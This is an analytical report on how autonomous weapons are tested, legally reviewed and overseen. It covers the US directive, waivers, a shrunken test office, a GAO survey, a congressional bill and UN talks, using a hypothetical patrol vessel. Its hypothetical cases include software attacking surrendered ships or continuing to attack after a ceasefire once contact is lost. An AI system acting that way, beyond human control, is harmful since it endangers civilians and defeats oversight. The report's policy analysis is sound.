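| Time, area and other limits | The design makes the weapon finish within them, stop or ask an operator. | No separate check |
| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it. | No separate check |
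| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful. | The safeguards exist, and somebody is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use. |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action. | The tests have assessed performance, and developers have shown that they can correct the software quickly. |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed the full review. |

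Both lists also require consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI. Before fielding, the officials also check that trained operators can readily understand the controls and what the weapon is doing.

The officials check the weapon's limits and the risk to non-targets as separate questions only at the first review, when they have a design but no measurements. The directive's general policy still requires confidence that a fielded weapon stays within its limits. But for the patrol vessel, the most useful evidence about ferries and fishing boats arrives between the two reviews, so it would be sensible for the officials to ask both questions again at the second.

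Neither list contains a pass mark, so if the team shows a rate of 1 unintended engagement in 1,000 patrols, the three officials decide whether that is good enough. The first review also matters to testers because it is the last low-cost opportunity to demand recording points, a separate emergency stop and access to the contractor's data.

### The waiver and the overdue revision

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries asks. The waiver clause covers the reviews and their checklists but doesn't mention the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it, so those duties apparently remain. But under a waiver, no senior reviewer has to confirm that they were carried out. The directive sets no time limit on waivers.

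Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it will last. Because the notice comes after the decision, the fleet of 20 patrol vessels could complete about 80 patrols before the committees learned of the waiver.

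Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the reviewers under the directive, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reported. He cited better technology, what enemies can now do and lessons from fighting Iran. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than expected when the directive was written. The Pentagon was asking for $55 billion for its main autonomous weapons group, about 240 times the group's current $225 million.

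The presidential memorandum ordering the update within 90 days is dated 5 June, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. Three months after the deadline, no new version seems to be public, and the 2023 text appears to remain in force. An unpublished revision is possible, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed the change only in June, in the report carried by NDTV. That doctrine describes AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

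The White House also ordered a yearly review of the directive. It gave the Pentagon and intelligence leaders 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. Two White House officials are to review the methods before any publication. Revising the directive every year would suit a fast-moving technology, but a weapon that takes three years to develop could then face different rules at its two reviews.

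### The 2024 operational testing manual

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems that distinguishes four sets of data. Developers use a training set to teach the software, a validation set to adjust it and a test set, shared with testers, to measure the result. Testers keep a fourth, independent set to themselves. It must share no items with the others, resemble real operations and include examples unlike those in training. For the patrol vessel, the independent set would contain the withheld types of ship. Testers are also expected to add to this set over time, which helps to replace types that developers have learned about.

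Testers are entitled to the training data and technical details of the software, and they work with the programme manager to write this access into contracts. A test plan has to state how often developers retrain the software, whether they do so during the tests, and which data are synthetic. The manual takes into account that training twice on the same data can produce two different models. Tests must cover the whole system with its operators and check whether the operators notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. The programme manager has to specify what would trigger new tests after fielding.

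These requirements are sensible, and several match methods that the patrol vessel's team would want anyway. Their main weakness is that the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI "and other advanced types of AI". The manual promises an update when test procedures for these mature. For now, it covers the patrol vessel's image recogniser, which was trained on labelled pictures, but not a planner that learned by trial and error or one built on a language model. The directive still requires rigorous testing of both kinds of planner, but testers have no equally detailed procedure for them, even though their decisions are the hardest to inspect.

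The manual probably still applies, because it has no expiry date and the June memorandum does not cancel it. But the memorandum orders the Pentagon to bring all relevant policies into line with the new aims, so the manual may be rewritten. How strictly it applies in practice also depends on the director of operational testing, who approves exceptions for the programmes that the director's office oversees.

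### What lawyers need from testers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but only a minority are known to have a standing procedure for these reviews. The United States has not ratified the treaty but has reviewed weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Its 2023 directive requires a legal review of each intended purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

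Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it can be aimed at a military target and its effects limited. Most guns and missiles pass these checks easily. The rules on attacks are harder to satisfy. They require the attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A crew normally applies these rules on the spot. The patrol vessel's software does part of that work, so the lawyers reviewing it need to know whether a commander who relies on it can comply.

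In its 2006 guide to the legal review of new weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises reviewers to consider the targeting mechanism's accuracy and reliability, including its failure rates. For the patrol vessel, the lawyers could ask the following questions.

| Legal question | Evidence from testers |
|---|---|
| Can the vessel tell permitted warships from other ships? | Error rates for each type of ship in each kind of weather and light, with the uncertainty in each rate |
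| Can it recognise ships that the law protects? | Trials with hospital ships and with warships that signal surrender |
| Does it limit harm to people near the target? | How far the weapon's effects reach, and how old the positions of nearby ships can be |
| Can the commander call off an attack? | How long a hold order takes to arrive, and what happens when the radio link fails |
| Where does the evidence stop? | A list of conditions that nobody tested |

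An accurate classifier is not enough to prevent unlawful attacks. A warship that has clearly surrendered is no longer a lawful target, although it still matches the target profile. If the attacking vessel's world model cannot record that a ship has surrendered, the planner may attack the ship even when the classifier has identified it correctly. Testers can find this gap quickly by checking what the model can record, but only if a lawyer has told them that surrender matters.

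Lawyers also need help interpreting the test results. Testers should give them the highest failure rate that the trials could not rule out, in a sentence they can copy into the legal review.

### Reviewing attacks that nobody can yet describe

Suppose a weapon fired at a warship has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting a nearby ferry instead and killing the 300 people on board. The expected civilian loss is 0.6 deaths. Whether that is excessive depends on the military advantage of sinking the warship, which may be large if the warship is about to attack a convoy and small if it is disabled and being towed home. When lawyers review the weapon, nobody knows which warship it will meet, what that ship will be doing or who will be nearby. The law also provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage that engineers could program.

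A stricter rule can replace the weighing. For example, the patrol vessel may not attack when another ship is within 1,000 metres of the target. Lawyers can examine that rule once, and testers can measure how often the vessel obeys it, but the navy gives up some lawful attacks. Before the patrol, the commander must still judge that sinking any ship of the named class, in that area and during those 48 hours, is worth the remaining risk.

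That judgment can become outdated. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire at hour 30 and the radio link is down, the vessel will keep attacking until hour 48. A shorter patrol would help, as would a rule that locks the weapons after a set time without contact, so the time limit is a legal safeguard as well as a technical one. More testing would not help, because the software would be working as designed.

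Lawyers can also approve the vessel conditionally, for example only for patrols with at most 200 contacts, in areas the commander has checked for neutral ships of the class. Such conditions help only if the commander knows about them, so they belong in the mission-planning software and the training as well as the legal file.

### Britain, Sweden and NATO

Britain is bound by Article 36, and military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre review new weapons during procurement. The ministry generally keeps the results private. Since 1974 Sweden has used a standing delegation of lawyers, doctors and experts in weapons and military operations, which can ask for design changes or limits on use. The Swedish arrangement seems well suited to the patrol vessel, because the delegation includes experts who can ask whether 240 patrols were independent. A separate strength of the American system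 is that leaders must decide on autonomy itself, as well as legality, in two senior reviews.

NATO does not approve its members' weapons, but its 2021 AI strategy commits them to a set of principles. One is that each AI application should have well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. The US Department of Defense's principle of reliability has almost the same wording. Allies can agree on this principle without accepting the same evidence that a weapon meets it. If American and British vessels patrolled neighbouring areas, each navy would rely on its own review and might not know how the other's planner had performed in busy waters.

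### A smaller test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 so that someone other than the service buying a weapon would judge whether it worked. The services' test agencies run the trials, and the director approves the test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results.

In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By August 2026 the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

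Hegseth argued in the memo that some of the office's work was redundant, was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. His argument has some merit, because the services can keep running trials without a second set of reviewers, and delays have drawbacks too. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, replied in a letter that one of the office's most important functions is to be open about whether major weapons are safe and effective. Other critics warned that the cuts could lead to expensive mistakes.

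For weapons with planners, the critics seem to have the better argument. Test figures can look better than they are if a team counts repeats of the same case as new evidence. A service that wants the vessel has little reason to check for this, and an office with half the staff has less time to do so. Until 2026, an outside reader could sometimes have caught this in a public report. The law still requires the director to report to Congress each year, so some scrutiny continues, but it now depends on a few members and their staff having the time and expertise.

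### The survey of ten AI projects

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of Pentagon AI projects on 14 October 2026. The office questioned ten officials about ten weapons and tools, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results.

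| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the division that teaches those principles, as of February | 3 of 10 |

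The first figure is not necessarily a bad sign, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked for them. The answers on monitoring are more troubling, because the directive requires a monitoring arrangement before fielding any autonomous weapon that needs senior review. An official who still answered "don't know" at that point should not get approval. However, some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

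The ten projects are also a small share of the more than 300 AI projects the Pentagon is building. Even if investigators had picked them at random, a result of 3 out of 10 would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The survey is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how common they are.

The principles come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is not a binding instruction. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow it, and officials said more access to expertise would help them do more. The Pentagon agreed with the accountability office's two recommendations, to clarify the duties of the body that oversees AI and to address the staff shortage. It had also told investigators it was unlikely to fill the seven empty posts.

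### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its terms. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A military service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. The Pentagon said the memo leaves the rules for using such weapons unchanged, and in November it issued a "corrected copy" of the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

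The Pentagon's reason is that drones threaten troops now. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This fairly corrects a system in which officials may be blamed for an accident but not for a weapon that arrived late. Ten days may also be enough for a gun that resembles one already in service.

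The limit on repeat reviews carries more risk, because a system can stay the same while its surroundings change. Suppose a counter-drone gun mistakes 1 in 10,000 friendly or civilian aircraft for a drone. At a desert base that sees two such aircraft a day, a mistake happens about once in 14 years. At a base beside an airport, where it sees 400 a day, a mistake happens about every 25 days. If officials treat both bases as the same use, they will rely on a review of the first that provides little information about the second. The wording allows a new review when a material change creates new risk, so the second base may get one only if officials count a new location as a material change.

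The memo does not cover the patrol vessel's attacks on warships. If the Pentagon later extended the 10-day limit to weapons like this vessel, then with weekly updates a new version would arrive before lawyers had finished reviewing the last. Lawyers and testers would then need to agree in advance which changes require a fresh legal review.

### The 2027 defence bill

Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced a bill on autonomous weapons on 8 June 2026. Two days later, the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that largely follows it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and writes the existing senior review into law. If the draft is enacted, the Pentagon will no longer be able to drop or weaken that review by rewriting its own directive.

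The draft goes further than the directive in several places. It would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an engagement, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses are probably the most valuable part of that record, because the worst errors happen too rarely to reveal a change.

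Some of the draft's wording would need interpretation. Operators can supervise the patrol vessel while its radio works, but nobody can intervene after the link fails, and it is unclear whether the draft permits that. Read strictly, the requirement to record logic would bar learned policies from choosing targets, because they have no logic that a person could read. The draft also makes the office of operational testing, which is shrinking, responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive enemies.

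Another part of the Senate bill would authorise a new command for robotic systems with its own authority over operational tests, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. The Pentagon is already moving in that direction with a plan, approved by Hegseth on 30 September, under which one task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. Testers who work beside users learn quickly what goes wrong, but the people responsible for deploying a weapon on schedule would also judge whether it was ready.

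None of this had become law by early December. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. A Senate vote to begin debate failed that month, with 50 of the 60 votes needed, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for the new command was doubtful. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the new Congress would have to start again under Democratic leadership. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the testing provisions would have a good chance of returning.

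### The UN talks

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

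Governments have already accepted language that the experts can build on, but little of it concerns testing. Principles from 2019 include risk assessment and mitigation during design, development, testing and deployment, and restate the existing duty to review new weapons. A 2023 report adds that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation, and train its operators. Neither document sets a standard for passing a test, specifies a test method or entitles one state to see another's results.

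The Red Cross has proposed since 2021 that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It has also proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use one. For example, a navy that had completed 30 patrols without incident but had no record of the planner's reasons would have to wait before using the weapon.

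It is hard to define what must be predictable. Nobody can predict which ship the patrol vessel will attack, or when, and a ban on weapons with that uncertainty would cover almost every weapon with a planner. If the ban covered only weapons with unpredictable effects, the vessel might be allowed, because its team can predict that it will stay inside its area and can put an upper limit on its rate of wrong attacks. But that limit holds only for conditions like those in the tests, so a state could call its weapon predictable by assuming a quiet sea.

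Other governments would permit these weapons within tested limits. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea proposed draft articles banning weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and requiring measures such as testing and limits on use for others. This position fits the technical evidence best, at least for limits on area and time, but it works less well for limits on target type and for crowded places. A useful rule would therefore have to link each limit to evidence, for example by requiring a state to record the conditions it tested and to forbid attacks outside them.

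Russia and some other states prefer to leave the matter to national review under existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. National reviewers can also see classified test results, which states have good reason to keep secret because they reveal how to defeat the weapon. But this approach depends on the quality of each state's institutions. Few states are known to have a standing review procedure, and a government in a hurry can shorten its reviews or halve its test office, as the United States has done.

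A binding treaty alone would not remove that weakness. An inspector could check that a vessel carries a clock, a separate position monitor and a lock on its weapons, but the owner could replace the planning software the next day. States could instead agree to share their test methods and the kinds of evidence they require, but not the results. This would reveal little about any one weapon while letting other governments see whether a claim of thorough testing had any basis.
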